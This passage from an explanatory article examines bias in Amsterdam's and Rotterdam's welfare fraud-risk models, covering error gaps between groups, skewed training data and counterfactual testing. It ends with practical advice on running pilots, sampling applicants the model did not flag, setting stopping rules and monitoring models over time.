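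Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a gap of 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, with a margin of about 4. A reversal for both sex and nationality is harder to explain by chance, although the two results come from the same people and aren't independent.

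The pilot's totals can't separate a change in applicants from a change in checking, because both would alter the same counts. To tell them apart, the city could mix flagged files from both periods and have experts judge them again without knowing the date, the applicant's nationality or the model's score. It could also score the pilot's applications with the original model to see how much the reweighting had mattered.

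### What the readable model contributed

The readable design helped people object to the model's inputs. The city presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the use of age, among other things. The developers removed age from the model, but the council still opposed the project. Reporters could later create a hypothetical applicant and see how each detail affected the score.

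None of this revealed the gap by nationality. A curve can show that extra addresses raise the score, but not that one group has more addresses on file or that investigators' past decisions made addresses look more suspicious than they are. The city found the gap only by comparing errors between groups, using nationality records that the model never received. The curves were the same on the older applications and in the pilot, so no one could have predicted the reversal from them.

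Räz's results support this distinction. At a threshold that found 80% of the people who became long-term unemployed, the readable Swiss model wrongly flagged a larger share of older jobseekers than of younger ones. Setting separate thresholds by age made these shares much more equal, but the model then found only 66% of the long-term unemployed.

### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam used a welfare fraud model from 2017 to 2021 with far less scrutiny. Its 500 decision trees combined 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports found a script in the city's code for checking whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it hadn't used the script. It said it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove, so it did test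 for bias, but too late.

About half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. This mismatch mattered less than the similar one in Amsterdam because Rotterdam ranked everyone and investigated roughly the top 10%. Inflating everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change their order.

Uneven selection of records changes what a model learns. Some of Rotterdam's records came from random checks, and others from anonymous tips or investigations of a chosen group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more fraud than other checks and more often concern women, the model will learn to rate women as riskier. The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative file would have had about 880. Age was still the model's most important input, and younger people got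 higher scores.

Lighthouse Reports tested the model by scoring copies of the same records with one characteristic changed. When every record listed poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when every record listed good Dutch. The reporters didn't have the outcomes, so they could compare how often the model flagged each group but not how often it was wrong. Amsterdam's city council and the public could learn about wrong flags only because the city had collected outcomes by group.

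### How to run a trial

Amsterdam's first test is a good example to follow because it used recent applications and had no consequences for the applicants. Developers should run a test like it after every correction as well as before. Amsterdam checked its reweighted model on old applications and then went straight to live ones. It could first have run the model for a few months while caseworkers made the decisions without seeing its scores. That would also have let the city compare the model with caseworkers' unaided decisions, which it later could not do.

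Staff also need to check a random sample of the people the model didn't flag. Suppose a model flags 400 of 1,600 applicants, and 250 of the flags turn out to be wrong. Nobody can tell from this how many problems it missed. If staff then check 200 of the other 1,200 at random and find 10 problems, the model probably missed about 60. That would mean it found 150 of about 210 problems, a false negative rate of about 29%, and wrongly flagged 250 of about 1,390 applicants without problems, a false positive rate of about 18%. With only 10 problems in the sample, the number missed could be anywhere from about 24 to 96. Separate figures for each group need larger samples. These checks are a burden on people nobody suspects, so they should start with paperwork rather than a home visit.

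The city should also decide in advance what result would stop the trial. Amsterdam ended its project because it couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty, a standard that no trial can meet. A workable rule might be to stop if the gap in wrong flags is clearly above 3 percentage points, and to expand only if it is clearly below. With 800 people in each of two groups and wrong flags around 10%, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a pilot of 1,600 would often be inconclusive. Halving the margin takes 6,400 applications, or about a year at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which seems statistically reasonable. But more live testing would have exposed more people to wrongful investigations.

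Checks have to continue after a successful trial, because the people being scored keep changing. Räz trained each model on one year's jobseekers and tested it on the next year's, and accuracy tended to fall over time. A city that checks every month will get more false alarms than one that checks once, so it needs to set stricter limits or confirm the result on a second batch of cases.

Someone also has to keep the exact data and model used in each check. When Amsterdam re-ran its analysis for the reporters, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report.

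The same checks should cover the caseworkers, who resumed screening applications after the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times as of June 2025.
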